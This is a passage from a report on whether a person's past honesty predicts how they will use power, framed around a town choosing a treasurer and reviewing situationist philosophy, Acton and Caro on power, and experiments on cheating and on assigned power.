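Doris accepts that people have *local traits*, which are stable over time but tied to a particular kind of situation. A review of his book *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a man who is reliably honest at work but not at home or with friends.

If the treasurer has only local traits, her record supports a narrow description, such as "honest with small sums that her friends will check", and a reference from the chess club would be very weak evidence of how she would act in the new job. The town should then look for someone whose earlier situation resembled the new one in relevant ways, perhaps a deputy who handled large contracts in a city with lax auditing.

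It is hard to know how closely the situations must match. According to the review, Doris gives no principled answer, and a trait might be as narrow as honesty about financial disclosure. Doris expects local traits to be extremely narrow, so that someone might regularly help in one situation and regularly fail to help in another that looks much the same. If so, even the deputy's record might not transfer, and the town could learn how someone handles the office only by giving it to them, as in the Greek proverb. The survey of everyday dishonesty in the previous section gives some reason to think traits are broader than that, since people's answers were only a little less consistent between areas of life than within them. Very narrow traits would have produced a much larger drop in consistency.

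### Virtue is rare, or the psychologists drew the lines in the wrong place

The most common reply to Harman and Doris is that their conclusion is true and that Aristotle would have agreed. He thought that few people are virtuous and that most avoid wrongdoing because they fear penalties. This reply may rescue his ethics, but it makes vetting harder, because if virtue is rare and clean records are common, most people with clean records are not virtuous.

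Rachana Kamtekar and Gopal Sreenivasan question whether psychologists should decide which situations are alike. Sreenivasan criticizes the research on schoolchildren. A boy who pockets a stray coin but would never copy an answer looks inconsistent to a psychologist who classes both acts as dishonest. But the boy may believe in finders keepers, and so not regard taking the coin as stealing. Hartshorne and May had seen this problem, and they required that a child in a stealing test feel that he was taking money from a particular person or institution. It is hard to know whether every child given a puzzle box with a dime in it felt that. Kamtekar argues more generally that people act consistently relative to their own values, goals and plans, so conduct that looks erratic to an observer may make sense to the person acting.

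Mischel eventually reached a similar view. He and Yuichi Shoda studied children at a summer camp and recorded how each one behaved in particular situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. One child might become aggressive when teased and another might not. Mischel and Shoda describe personality as a stable set of such if–then patterns, so a person's conduct changes with the situation while their personality stays the same. The "if" is the situation as the person experiences it.

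The town would therefore need to ask how the candidate understands each job. She may have been scrupulous at the club because the cash belonged to people she knew. If she thinks city money belongs to nobody in particular, the two jobs differ in what governs her behaviour, even if the accounts look similar. The idea is useful, but almost any inconsistency can be explained away by redescribing the situation afterwards. It helps with prediction only if someone can find out how the candidate sees the new job before she takes it.

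Christian Miller thinks most people have global traits, which operate across many situations, but he doesn't consider these traits virtues. He calls them *mixed traits* because they combine good dispositions with bad ones. John Sabini and Maury Silver's explanation of the bystander experiments shows how that could work. They argue that people who sat still while a stranger cried out were confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves. Someone can be kind and also dread looking foolish, and which trait determines their behaviour depends on who else is in the room. Similarly, a treasurer might be careful with money and hate to disappoint people. Both traits would serve her well at the club, and she would have no reason to suspect a conflict until the mayor asked her for a favour.

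Miller's account seems to fit the evidence so far best. It allows for both the weak common factor in the children's tests and the large shifts in Milgram's experiments. The town could also use it to look for the circumstances in which an otherwise decent candidate gives in.

### What the view predicts about power

If the situation decides, people who gain the same kind of power under the same rules should come to behave alike, whatever their records. Doris thinks it is usually safest to predict that a person will do roughly what most people do in that situation. The town would then learn more from how its last five treasurers behaved than from the next one's references. Changing the auditing rules should alter conduct more than replacing the treasurer, and someone who leaves office should go back to behaving like everyone else.

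The view does not predict that power alone makes people cruel. In the top row of Milgram's table, participants could hurt the learner, a stranger, as much as they liked, with nobody urging them on and no fear of revenge, and 3 per cent used the maximum. They had power without temptation, since they gained nothing from the learner's pain. The figure was higher when an authority demanded that participants hurt the learner, which is why the historian Christopher Browning drew on Milgram to explain how ordinary policemen became killers. To predict how someone will use an office, a situationist therefore asks what the office rewards and who gives its holder orders.

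However, Milgram's participants held their roles for less than an hour and could do nothing to change them. People who gain real power have usually sought it. They keep it for years, and they can change the situation that is supposed to govern them. One treasurer may ask for a stricter audit, while another may get the auditor dismissed. Within a year the two would be working in very different situations of their own making.

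## The views that power corrupts and that power reveals

When a treasurer gets the auditor dismissed, the office may have made her worse, or it may have let her do what she had always wanted. The Victorian historian Lord Acton represents the first explanation, and Robert Caro, the biographer of the New York planner Robert Moses and of President Lyndon Johnson, represents the second. Both views sound like warnings about power, and people often confuse them, but they have different implications for what the town can learn from twelve years at a chess club.

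### Acton's letter to Creighton

Acton's famous line, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," was about how historians should judge dead rulers, not how to choose officials. It comes from *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887), letters he exchanged with the clergyman Mandell Creighton after reviewing part of Creighton's history of the papacy. Acton accused Creighton of presuming that popes and kings had done no wrong. He wrote that any presumption should go against holders of power and grow with their power, because the law seldom reaches them while they are alive.

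In the next sentence of the letter, Acton also says that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have only influence, and that authority adds the tendency or the certainty of corruption. So he thought that people who reach the top are usually bad before office can corrupt them.

Creighton conceded in his reply that the morality of men in power is almost always lower than that of most people, but he blamed their position. He argued that a pope acts for an institution, and that wrongdoing for an institution troubles the conscience less than wrongdoing for private gain. He called the rulers he studied "men like myself, sorely tempted by the possession of power". This view is close to situationism, since it suggests that Creighton might have done much the same in their place.

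### Caro's reply to Acton

In *Robert Caro*, an interview with Coutu for the Harvard Business Review, Caro said that the more he studied power, the less he believed that it always corrupts. He thinks that power always reveals, because once a leader no longer needs anybody, we can see "how he always wanted to treat people". Acton wrote that power "tends to" corrupt, words Caro omits when quoting him, so Acton could have agreed with much of this, at least where power is less than absolute.

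Caro's explanation is mainly about concealment. The Millions' *America's Jug-Eared Achilles* quotes a passage from *The Passage of Power* in which he writes that a man still seeking power has to hide his aims from the people whose support he needs, but has less need to do so as his power grows. Johnson was good at this. In the interview, Caro describes how Johnson attached himself to lonely, powerful older men who had no sons, including Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, and Senator Richard Russell. Johnson had Russell to brunch on Sundays and Rayburn to dinner because, a friend said, he didn't want either "daddy" to see how he acted with the other.

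Caro's claim that power reveals cannot be proved wrong if whatever a leader does with power counts as what he always wanted. Testing it requires evidence of what the leader wanted beforehand. Truthdig's *Robert Caro, LBJ and the Pursuit of Power* also quotes Caro as saying that "power can cleanse", and in an article in The Profile he gives Rayburn and Al Smith, a governor of New York, as examples. If power made Smith a better man, then it changed him, which conflicts with the claim that power reveals. If it only let him act on good intentions he already had, then it did not cleanse him.

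Caro's evidence is also narrow. He chose Moses and Johnson because they were exceptionally good at getting and using power, so they may also have been exceptionally good at hiding things. Other biographers of Johnson disagree with him. *A review of The Passage of Power*, in the Claremont Review of Books, reports that one of them, Woods, refused to read Caro's books on Johnson and called his work untrustworthy, though the reviewer attributes this partly to snobbery.

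### How power might change conduct

The psychologist David Kipnis theorized in the 1970s that controlling people lowers one's opinion of them. Suppose a manager can dock her workers' pay. When the work gets done, she credits her orders and threats rather than the workers' skill or goodwill. She therefore thinks less of them and more of herself, and keeps her distance, which makes it easier to exploit them. Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, cite Kipnis for the point that power usually brings a sense of entitlement, but add that its consequences are not always predictably bad.

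On this account, the harm should come from control over other people, not from freedom in general. *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* (University of Kent, 2018) describes three studies of employees in Poland and the United States whose results fit this account. Power over others was associated with aggression and exploitation, while control over one's own life had the opposite effect. High office tends to bring both kinds of control, so its effects on the same person can conflict.

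Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, proposed a broader theory based on two systems of motivation. The approach system drives people towards things they want, and the inhibition system interrupts what they are doing when they face a threat of punishment. Powerful people have more rewards and more freedom, which activates the approach system. They feel better, pay more attention to rewards, think more automatically and act with less restraint. People without power face more threats and constraints, so their inhibition system is more active.

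Guinote (2016) revised the theory in *How Power Affects People* after reviewing more than a decade of research. She argues that power mostly makes people pursue the goals that are on their minds, which are more often about work than pleasure. These goals may come from the person's character, but also from the job or the task at hand. This complicates Caro's view that power reveals character, because what an official does with power may show only what the official wanted at the time.

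The theory does not settle whether Acton or Caro is right. If everyone has much the same selfish impulses, removing restraint makes everyone worse by a similar amount, as Acton would expect. If people's impulses differ, removing restraint reveals those differences, as Caro would expect.

Freedom from punishment can also change how people act without changing their character. An official who learns that nobody can dismiss her may start stealing immediately, though her character is the same as before. Acton distrusted rulers because they could escape punishment, and Glaucon argued that anyone who could escape it would act unjustly.

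Flattery is different because it can mislead someone who means well. A treasurer surrounded by people like Johnson would stop hearing that she was wrong. Guinote reports that powerful people also take less advice, and that in one experiment they divided money more selfishly when the recipients gave compliant feedback and more fairly when the feedback was candid.

Habituation could also make a sincere person worse. A treasurer who has padded one expense claim by fifty dollars compares the next claim with that one, so padding it by a hundred seems a small step. In notes of advice to historians, Acton mentions the sinner who is "hardened and proof against Repentance". Habituation should worsen conduct gradually over years in office, whereas freedom from punishment could change it at once. With habituation, an official's worst acts might therefore come long after any probation period.

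### A shift for everyone, or differences that were hidden

The contrast is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that six people each get a score for misconduct, where a higher score is worse. Part of the score is ordinary carelessness and rudeness, m, which shows in any setting. The rest comes from d, the harm a person would do if nobody could stop them. Without power, they have to restrain themselves, and only a tenth of d shows:

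score without power = m + d/10

If power reveals, it removes the restraint, and differences in d that were hard to see become ten times as large:

score with power = m + d

If power corrupts, it adds the same amount to everyone's earlier score. An increase of 18 makes the average score in office the same under both claims, 23.5:

score with power = score without power + 18

| Person | m | d | Without power | With power, if power corrupts | With power, if power reveals |
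|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3 | 0 | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 20 | 4 | 22 | 22 |
| Cleo | 2 | 30 | 5 | 23 | 32 |
| Dan | 0 | 60 | 6 | 24 | 60 |
| Eve | 7 | 0 | 7 | 25 | 7 |
| Finn | 7 | 10 | 8 | 26 | 17 |

If power corrupts, early conduct perfectly predicts how the six people rank in office, with a correlation of 1. The town should still choose Ada, but it should not expect her to behave as well as she did at the chess club. In office, even she behaves much worse than Finn did without power.

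If power reveals character, the correlation between the early record and conduct in office is only about 0.14. If the town chose between two of the six by picking the one with the better record, it would get the better official in 9 of the 15 possible pairs. Dan is by far the worst official, but his early record is middling because he is never careless or rude. Eve and Finn have the worst early records but are the second and third best officials.

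Multiplying everyone's whole score by ten would not have changed the ranking. The record misleads because the town can infer little about d from m and because, without power, m obscures most of the differences in d.

How well past behaviour predicts conduct in power depends on how much was hidden, and writers who say that power reveals disagree about this. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Power doesn't corrupt. It exposes leaders as they really are* (2019), the organisational psychologist Adam Grant calls power an amplifier and notes that in the late 1930s a judge threatened to disbar the young Richard Nixon over doubts about his ethics. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) likewise tells readers to look at people's past behaviour and not to expect it to change dramatically once they have power. This advice is sound if the differences between people were already visible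 on a small scale, but it could fail badly for someone who conceals as well as Caro's Johnson did.

Acton's view can be modified too. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* argues that power "does not corrupt everyone equally". If power makes Dan worse by 54 points and leaves Ada as she was, their scores in office are exactly those in the last column. Scores before and after an appointment therefore cannot show whether Dan changed or had been that way all along. The town would have needed to test him in private beforehand to find out.

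### The people who seek power

*Selection* means that the people who gain power already differ from everyone else. In the purest version of this view, power has no effect on anyone, and rulers behave worse than other people because worse people become rulers. Acton's remark about great men suggests this view.

Selection for power can depend on what people want and on what others look for in a leader, and neither helps an honest candidate much. Guinote reports that dominance, the drive to gain power over others, best predicts who will rise, partly because assertive people seem competent even when they are no more competent than anyone else. In one survey, three quarters of British Members of Parliament considered decisiveness the most important quality in a prime minister, while 32 per cent considered honesty important.

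Selection can also make power look more corrupting than it is. If power reveals, and only Ben, Cleo and Dan want the job, officials score 38 on average instead of 23.5. Grant makes a similar objection to the Stanford prison experiment, in which students who played guards mistreated students who played prisoners. The researchers had recruited volunteers for "a study of prison life". Other psychologists found that people who signed up for a prison study scored about 26 per cent higher on aggression and on belief in social dominance than people who signed up for psychological studies in general.

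Selection and corruption may also reinforce each other. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes research in which power increased people's sense of entitlement and readiness to exploit others, especially in those who wanted power most. A town that fills the post from its keenest applicants would then start with worse candidates, and power would corrupt them further.

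### What could separate the three

Studying rulers alone cannot separate these explanations. A cruel king may have become cruel on the throne, hidden his cruelty until he was safe, or gained the throne because he was cruel. A blameless early life like Tiberius's does not show which explanation is right. Biographers who look for warnings in someone's youth already know how that person turned out, and many young lawyers must have annoyed a judge, as Nixon did, without later abusing power.

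A better study would start before anyone had power. Researchers would privately tempt a large group of people, ask which of them wanted power, and then give it to some of them by lottery. The lottery would rule out selection, because winners and losers would start out alike on average. If the winners then behaved worse than the losers, power would have had an effect.

The researchers would then need to find out whether power had changed the winners or only revealed what they were already like. If it only revealed them, the private test should predict who behaves badly in office. Some years later, the researchers would take the power away and repeat the test on both winners and losers. The winners should now do worse than the losers, even in private, if power had corrupted them, but the two groups should still do equally well if it had only revealed them.

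Guinote describes a small experiment that uses part of this design. High-ranking five-year-olds gave fewer stickers to a child in need than low-ranking ones did, whether their rank came from their own dominance or from the experimenters. Selection cannot explain the result for children whose rank the experimenters assigned, but rank could have either made those children more selfish or freed them to act on selfishness they already had.

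Guinote suggests moving the same people through different groups and tasks to separate the effects of character and situation. Psychologists are unlikely to be able to assign control of a town's budget and police at random, so their experiments usually involve small amounts of power that last about an hour.

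## Whether honesty in small matters predicts honesty when much is at stake

A new city treasurer can be tempted by the large budget she controls on her first day, before anyone has begun to fear or flatter her. Temptation is easier to study when it comes without power. Researchers can ask whether people who cheat for a few coins also cheat when they could gain far more.

If character carries over, the people who cheat for small sums should largely be the same people who cheat for large ones, although others may join them as the sum grows. If the situation decides how people act, petty cheating should predict little once the setting changes, and most people's conduct should change together when the prizes or risks do. Caro's view that power reveals character suggests that a clean record will mislead wherever fear of punishment produced it. Acton wrote about office rather than money, so no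 firm prediction follows from his view here.

A larger gain and a lower risk of punishment have quite different effects on honesty, though many arguments about "high stakes" do not distinguish between them.

### From a die roll to an unpaid fare

At a tram and bus stop in Lyon, recruiters with badges marked "survey" invited passengers who had no monthly pass to join a study of transport. They asked the passengers to keep any used ticket, which would be replaced. In a temporary laboratory 60 metres away, each passenger rolled a die inside a sealed cup that only they could see into, and reported the colour that came up. They were paid nothing for reporting blue, €3 for yellow and €5 for red. An assistant then offered to exchange their ticket for a free day pass, and 102 of the 244 passengers had no valid ticket.

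*Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field* (Dai, Galeotti and Villeval, 2016) compared passengers with and without tickets in a die game in which honest players would report red a third of the time. Red was claimed by 64 per cent of those without a ticket and 46 per cent of those with one, a correlation of about 0.18. Some of the people who claimed red really had rolled it, and allowing for them raises the correlation between lying about the die and dodging the fare to roughly 0.3. Half of those who claimed red had dodged the fare that day, as had about a third of the rest.

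The passengers also played a game in which they chose whether to buy a €1.70 ticket for an imaginary bus. They knew that there were no inspectors, but this time the experimenters could see what each person chose. Thirty-three people had no ticket for their real journey but wrote in a questionnaire that they never travelled without one. With the die, they claimed red as often as the passengers who admitted to dodging fares. In the bus game, they skipped the fare on only 23 per cent of trips, compared with 55 per cent for ticketless passengers who admitted to dodging. Dai and colleagues think that these people cared about their image and behaved better when someone could check. The group is small, and a few may have lost their tickets, but they seem to have concealed their dishonesty when their choices were recorded, even though nobody could have punished them.

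*Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct* (Cohn and Maréchal, 2015) compared how Swiss pupils acted in a cheating experiment with how they behaved at school. Each of 162 pupils aged 12 to 20 received an envelope with ten half-franc coins. They tossed each coin behind a partition and could keep it if it came up heads. On average they kept 63 per cent of the coins, which suggests that they lied about roughly a quarter of the tosses that came up tails. Their teachers, who did not see the results, rated how often each pupil disrupted lessons, missed school or failed to do homework.

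Pupils who took all ten coins scored about half a standard deviation worse on these ratings than pupils who took five, after allowing for age, sex, intelligence and family background. That compares the greediest pupils with the apparently honest ones. Across the whole group, the published figures imply that taking one standard deviation more coins went with only about 0.2 standard deviations more misbehaviour. Adding the coins to everything else the researchers knew about a pupil raised the share of variance they could explain from 30 to 33 per cent. Skipping homework isn't quite dishonesty, so the experiment may have measured a general readiness to break rules.

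Cohn and Maréchal list similar results from other groups. Indian nurses who claimed better die rolls were absent from work more often, prisoners who claimed more winning coin tosses broke more prison rules, and milk sellers who cheated in an experiment were more likely to water down their milk.

### Why one experiment found nothing

Potters and Stoop (2016), in *Do cheaters in the lab also cheat in the field?*, paid participants by bank transfer after a cheating task and deliberately overpaid some of them by €5. They then sent an email that stated the correct amount and asked whether the money had arrived, so anyone who wanted to keep the surplus had to ignore the question or give a misleading answer. Cheating in the task correlated at 0.31 with keeping quiet about the overpayment. Dai and colleagues ran a similar test with students in Lyon. Of the 93 students they overpaid, 78 kept the extra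 €5, and these students had claimed the best die result more often than the 15 who returned it (65 per cent against 40).

An experiment at the University of Essex between 2017 and 2019 had a different outcome. The 249 participants saw a list of 60 colours for five seconds and silently picked one. They then saw three short lists and could earn up to £5 by saying that their colour was in one of them. None of the short lists contained a colour from the long one, so the researchers knew that every such claim was a lie. About 59 per cent of the participants lied. A few days later, they all wrote down how much they had earned in the whole session and received whatever they wrote, up to £26. A hidden code on the forms let the researchers compare each claim with the true amount.

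Of the participants who left their form in a locker and later collected the cash there, 19 per cent claimed too much, compared with 5 per cent of those who had to hand the form to an experimenter. There was no detectable link between lying about the colours and overclaiming in either group, with a correlation of 0.04 for the lockers and 0.08 face to face.

Base rates partly explain the low correlation. In the locker group, about 66 per cent lied about the colours but only 19 per cent overclaimed. Even if every overclaimer had also lied about the colours, most of the colour liars would have reported their earnings truthfully, and the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.35. The actual correlation was much lower because overclaiming was about as common among people who had been honest about the colours as among those who had lied.

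The second temptation also differed in kind. Writing a false sum on a payment form feels closer to theft than keeping quiet about an overpayment, which only leaves someone else's mistake uncorrected. Someone may be willing to lie about a colour she is thinking of and still refuse to falsify the form. If so, the colour game does not measure the kind of honesty that the form requires.

Chance may explain the rest. With 123 people in the locker group, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from about −0.14 to 0.22. Potters and Stoop appear to have overpaid only about 50 people, which would put theirs anywhere from just above zero to more than 0.5. They also seem to have picked the highest and lowest scorers, and leaving out the people in the middle tends to inflate a correlation. The Essex participants also played a more usual guessing game with a die, and in the locker group their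 answers correlated with overclaiming at 0.16. These results are all compatible with a true correlation of around 0.2, about what Hartshorne and May found among schoolchildren.

In all these experiments, the stakes were as low outside the laboratory as inside it. Dai and colleagues regard this as a strength, since it lets them change the setting without changing the prize. It also means that the town can use their result to judge whether honesty carries over from one setting to another, but not from fifty dollars to a million.

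### Professionals with a record

For larger sums, researchers have to study people who got caught. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru collected the disciplinary records of financial advisers throughout the United States from 2005 to 2015. They counted misconduct such as unsuitable investments, unauthorised trades and fraud, and the typical settlement with a customer was about $40,000. About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

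The absolute rates are low. About 6 advisers in 1,000 committed new misconduct in a given year. Advisers with a record offended at five times that rate, or 30 in 1,000, so 97 per cent of them had no detected misconduct in a given year. If they make up 7 per cent of advisers, they account for 35 per cent of new misconduct, and advisers with clean records account for the other 65 per cent. A firm that refused to hire anyone with a record could expect its rate to fall from 6 in 1,000 to a little over 4. That would be a worthwhile reduction for a large firm, but most of the misconduct would remain.

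The ratio of five may also exaggerate how much character carries over. Regulators and employers watch an adviser more closely after a first offence, so they catch more of the later ones. Many offenders also stay in the industry and sell similar products to similar customers, so the finding is better evidence that conduct persists over time than that it carries over to different situations.

Robert Davidson, Aiyesha Dey and Abbie Smith studied whether executives' conduct in private life predicts fraud at work. They compared executives at companies accused of accounting fraud with executives at similar companies that were not, and searched their records for legal trouble outside work, from driving offences to domestic violence. Chief executives and finance chiefs with such a record were more likely to commit fraud. A taste for expensive cars, boats and houses did not predict fraud by the executives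 themselves, but other insiders committed more fraud at companies whose chief executives had that taste.

This is close to the town's question, because a driving offence is a small matter and accounting fraud is a large one. However, a comparison that starts from known frauds shows little about how likely an executive is to commit one. Suppose 1 in 100 executives without a record commits fraud, and a record triples the risk. Then 97 in 100 executives with a record would still not commit fraud.

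In 2015, hackers published the customer data of Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people who want affairs. *Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) searched the data for police officers, financial advisers, senior executives and people accused of white-collar crime. Advisers with a record of misconduct and defendants in cases brought by the US financial regulator were twice as likely as their peers to have used the site. Treasury & Risk's *CFOs Who Cheat on Spouse Are Twice as Likely to Cheat* (2019) reports that the study covered about 11,000 people and quotes Griffin's conclusion that cheating in one context "carries over to cheating in others".

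The data are unusual because they show what people did when they thought nobody would find out. A character reference cannot show that. But the customer list would be of little use for screening. UT Austin's *Marital Infidelity and Professional Misconduct Linked, Study Shows* puts the number of paid accounts in the United States at one million, or about 4 for every 1,000 adults. If professionals used the site at that rate and offenders at twice that rate, checking the list would flag only 8 of every 1,000 offenders. Even if one professional in twenty had an account, and offenders were still twice as likely to have one, the check would miss nine offenders in ten.

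These three studies support the trait view about how people rank in honesty. People who break rules in one part of life are more likely than others to break them elsewhere, including where large sums are involved. But as with the invented figures for club treasurers, a clean record is much weaker evidence of later conduct than a bad one.

### Raising the prize

None of this shows how the same sort of person behaves as the prize grows. Kajackaite and Gneezy tested this with prizes from $1 to $50. In one version of their game, participants rolled a die in private and won if they reported a five. In the other, they first thought of a number and won if they said that the die had matched it. Nobody could check the number a participant had thought of, whereas an experimenter might conceivably have found a way to see the die. An honest player wins one time in six in either version, so the share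 of liars can be estimated with the formula given earlier for private coin tosses.

| Prize | Said they won, die only | Estimated liars | Said they won, number in the head | Estimated liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 10% | 32% | 18% |
| $5 | 29% | 15% | 47% | 36% |
| $20 | 33% | 20% | 41% | 29% |
| $50 | 23% | 8% | 49% | 39% |

Larger rewards increased lying only when people did not need to fear exposure. When they did, the estimated share of liars was 10 per cent at $1 and 8 per cent at $50. Without that fear, it rose from 18 per cent at $1 to 39 per cent at $50. Each estimate is rough because it comes from 75 people, but the difference between 8 and 39 per cent at $50 is too large to attribute to chance.

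Kajackaite and Gneezy explain this with a simple rule. A person lies if

gain − C − F > 0

where C is how much that person dislikes lying and F is the fear of exposure. A larger prize increases the gain, but it can also increase F, because participants may suspect that someone will investigate a claim worth $50. In the second version F is close to zero, and only C holds people back.

If C is a fixed price for each person, the rule implies that everyone in the town who lies for $1 would also lie for $50, so a small lie would be a very reliable warning. Honesty over $1 would be much less reassuring. Of 100 people, 18 would lie for either prize, 21 only for the larger one and 61 for neither, so about a quarter of the 82 who were honest over $1 would lie for $50. These people have the untriggered disposition described at the start of the report, because nobody has yet offered their price. However,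 Kajackaite and Gneezy gave each participant only one prize, so they could not check whether individuals have stable prices.

Larger sums can make people more honest. Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal and two colleagues had assistants hand in supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, museums and other places in 40 countries, and recorded whether the employee who took the wallet contacted its owner. Employees did so for 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with about $13. In three countries, the researchers also tried about $94, and the rate rose again, to 72 per cent. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms* summarises their explanation as concern for the owner and a desire not to feel like a thief. More money increases the gain from keeping the wallet, but it also increases the owner's loss and makes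 keeping the wallet more obviously theft.

The country mattered more than the wallet's contents. For wallets with money, *To Steal or Not to Steal* gives a return rate of 82 per cent in Sweden and Denmark and 14 per cent in Peru. Each employee received only one wallet, so the experiment shows how the level of honesty changes with the sum and the country, but not whether the same person would have been honest with both sums.

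The British television game *Golden Balls* offered far more, with jackpots that averaged over $20,000. Two contestants secretly chose to split or steal the jackpot. If both chose to split, they shared it. If only one chose to steal, that person took everything, and if both did, neither got anything. Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler found that about half of the contestants chose to split. Contestants were more cooperative when the jackpot was small by the programme's standards, even if most people would take the sum seriously elsewhere. A treasurer who handles millions may likewise come to see ten thousand dollars as a trifle, though it is hard to say whether that would make her less inclined to take it or less ashamed of taking it. Stealing was within the rules, and contestants did it in front of a television audience, so the programme measured selfishness more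 than secret wrongdoing.

Economists have run many smaller experiments on sharing money. In a *dictator game*, one person decides how to divide a sum and the other must accept it. In an *ultimatum game*, the other person can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. A 2019 meta-analysis by Larney, Rotella and Barclay found that larger sums hardly changed the share people offered in ultimatum games and slightly reduced it in dictator games. That fits the die-roll results, since larger sums made people a little more selfish only when nobody could retaliate.

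### Lowering the risk

In New York, the enforcement of parking rules for diplomats changed while the benefit of breaking them stayed the same. Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore parking tickets because they had immunity. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel counted about 150,000 unpaid tickets over the five years before that. The city then gained the right to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, and unpaid tickets fell by about 98 per cent.

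This result strongly supports situationism, but the years without enforcement also provide evidence for the opposing view. Diplomats from Sweden and Norway left no tickets unpaid, while those from Kuwait left around 250 each per year. In general, diplomats from countries with more corruption left more tickets unpaid. All of them parked in the same city and had the same immunity, so the differences came from something they brought with them, whether character, the norms of their country or what their own ministry would tolerate.

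Someone vetting these diplomats who had watched them only under strict enforcement would have seen almost no differences between them, and could not have predicted how much they would differ without it. This is what we would expect if Caro is right. The evidence concerns national averages and a minor offence, so it is only suggestive about individuals and embezzlement. Still, together with the die rolls, it indicates that the town should worry more about whether anyone will check the accounts than about the size of the budget.

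### People who avoid temptation

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who faced which temptation. Houdek (2017), in *A Perspective on Research on Dishonesty*, objects that people outside the laboratory choose their jobs, some with temptation in mind. He describes an experiment in which participants could divide $10 with a stranger or take $9 and leave without the stranger learning of the game. About a third took the $9, although they could have stayed and kept all $10. In another experiment, participants who chose to have nobody verify their scores cheated more.

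Selection of this kind can help or hurt the town. People who know they are weak may avoid jobs with unaudited money, and a clean record that comes from avoiding temptation is little evidence of how someone would handle it. People who want to steal may seek out those jobs. If they do, applicants for an unaudited post will be less honest on average than participants in an experiment with random assignment, and announcing a strict audit could improve the applicant pool by deterring people who want to steal.

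### The same people at both levels

To settle whether honesty in small matters predicts honesty in large ones, researchers would have to tempt the same people with small and large sums while keeping the risk of exposure the same. If each person has a fixed sum above which they will lie, nearly all of those who lie for a dollar should also lie for five thousand. If many of them turn honest when the sum is large, as the wallet experiment hints that some might, then lying for small sums is also a poor predictor of lying for large ones.

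An experiment by Gibson and colleagues, which Kajackaite and Gneezy describe, comes closest in design to testing this question. Participants played chief executives reporting their company's earnings, and each made the choice several times. A false report always paid 1.5 Swiss francs, while an honest one paid 0.3 to 1.5 francs. Lying rose from 18 to 79 per cent as the payment for honesty fell. But the most anyone could gain from a single lie was 1.2 francs, and the researchers had told participants that a false report was legal.

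A version with large prizes would be expensive. Suppose that 1,000 people each played a private guessing game for $5,000, with a one in ten chance of winning honestly. The prizes would cost $500,000 if everyone told the truth, but $2.3 million if 40 per cent were prepared to lie, and an ethics committee would have to approve paying most of that to people who lied. Researchers could spend less by running the experiment where wages are low, or by having new officials report a private die roll and then waiting for random audits of their accounts. The second option would take years, but it would measure the conduct that the town cares about.

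## What experiments on power have found

Experiments on power assign it at random, so differences in who tends to gain power can't explain their results. But the "power" ranges from real control over other people's pay to recalling a time when one was in charge.

### Remembered power and real power

The cheapest way to study power in an experiment is to ask people to write about a time when they had power over someone. A comparison group writes about an ordinary day or about being in someone else's power. According to BBC Science Focus' *Here's how the powerful lose touch with reality, according to neuroscience*, the psychologist Adam Galinsky pioneered this method in 2003. A second method assigns one participant the role of manager and another the role of subordinate. A third gives one participant actual control over how much money the others take home.

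Experiments that ask participants to write about a time they had power are the weakest test of its effects. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, warn that both these essays and assigned roles can produce *demand effects*, in which participants work out what the researchers expect and act accordingly. Writing an essay also gives participants no power over anyone, and they choose which memory to describe. If kind people remember helping a subordinate and selfish people remember getting their own way, the essay may only remind each group of its own habits, and power would seem to reveal character even if it had no effect.

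Some well-known results of this kind have failed to replicate. In 2006 Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who recalled having power became worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. About twenty laboratories repeated one of their experiments for Many Labs 3, a project published in 2016, and found almost no effect. In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested the claim that expansive "power poses" change behaviour. Among their 200 participants, those who held such a pose said they felt more powerful but took no more risks than the others.

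*Power Increases Hypocrisy* reported that powerful people condemned other people's cheating more than powerless people did, but cheated more themselves. Diederik Stapel, one of its authors, later admitted to fabricating data in other work. His admission is a reason to wait for an independent replication, though it doesn't show that anything is wrong with this paper.

*Are many sex/gender differences really power differences?* examined published power experiments with a *p-curve*, which checks whether significant results are mostly strong, as they should be if the effects are real, or cluster just inside the threshold for publication. The experiments passed as a group, so it would be wrong to dismiss the whole literature, but the test doesn't show which individual findings are real.

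### Leaders who set other people's pay

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave people real power. In their first study, they randomly chose 162 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders and gave each of them one or three followers from the other students in the room. By default, the leader earned 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that each follower got 20 more, or take an extra 50 points, which reduced the followers' total by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and reduced the followers' total by 180.

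Points were worth about 5.6 US cents each, so a leader could gain about $2.80 or $8.40 by destroying a slightly larger amount of other people's money. Followers had no say and never learned who their leader was. Having more followers or more options counted as having more power, following Sturm and Antonakis's definition of power as discretion combined with the means to impose one's will on others.

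The estimated chance that a leader would choose an antisocial option was 39 per cent with one follower and three options, and 78 per cent with three followers and four options.

In the second study, which had 168 leaders, the students also completed the HEXACO personality questionnaire, which includes the Honesty-Humility scale, several weeks before the game. On the day of the game, before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all the students what a responsible leader should do and told them the result. Only about 3 per cent had approved of the antisocial option.

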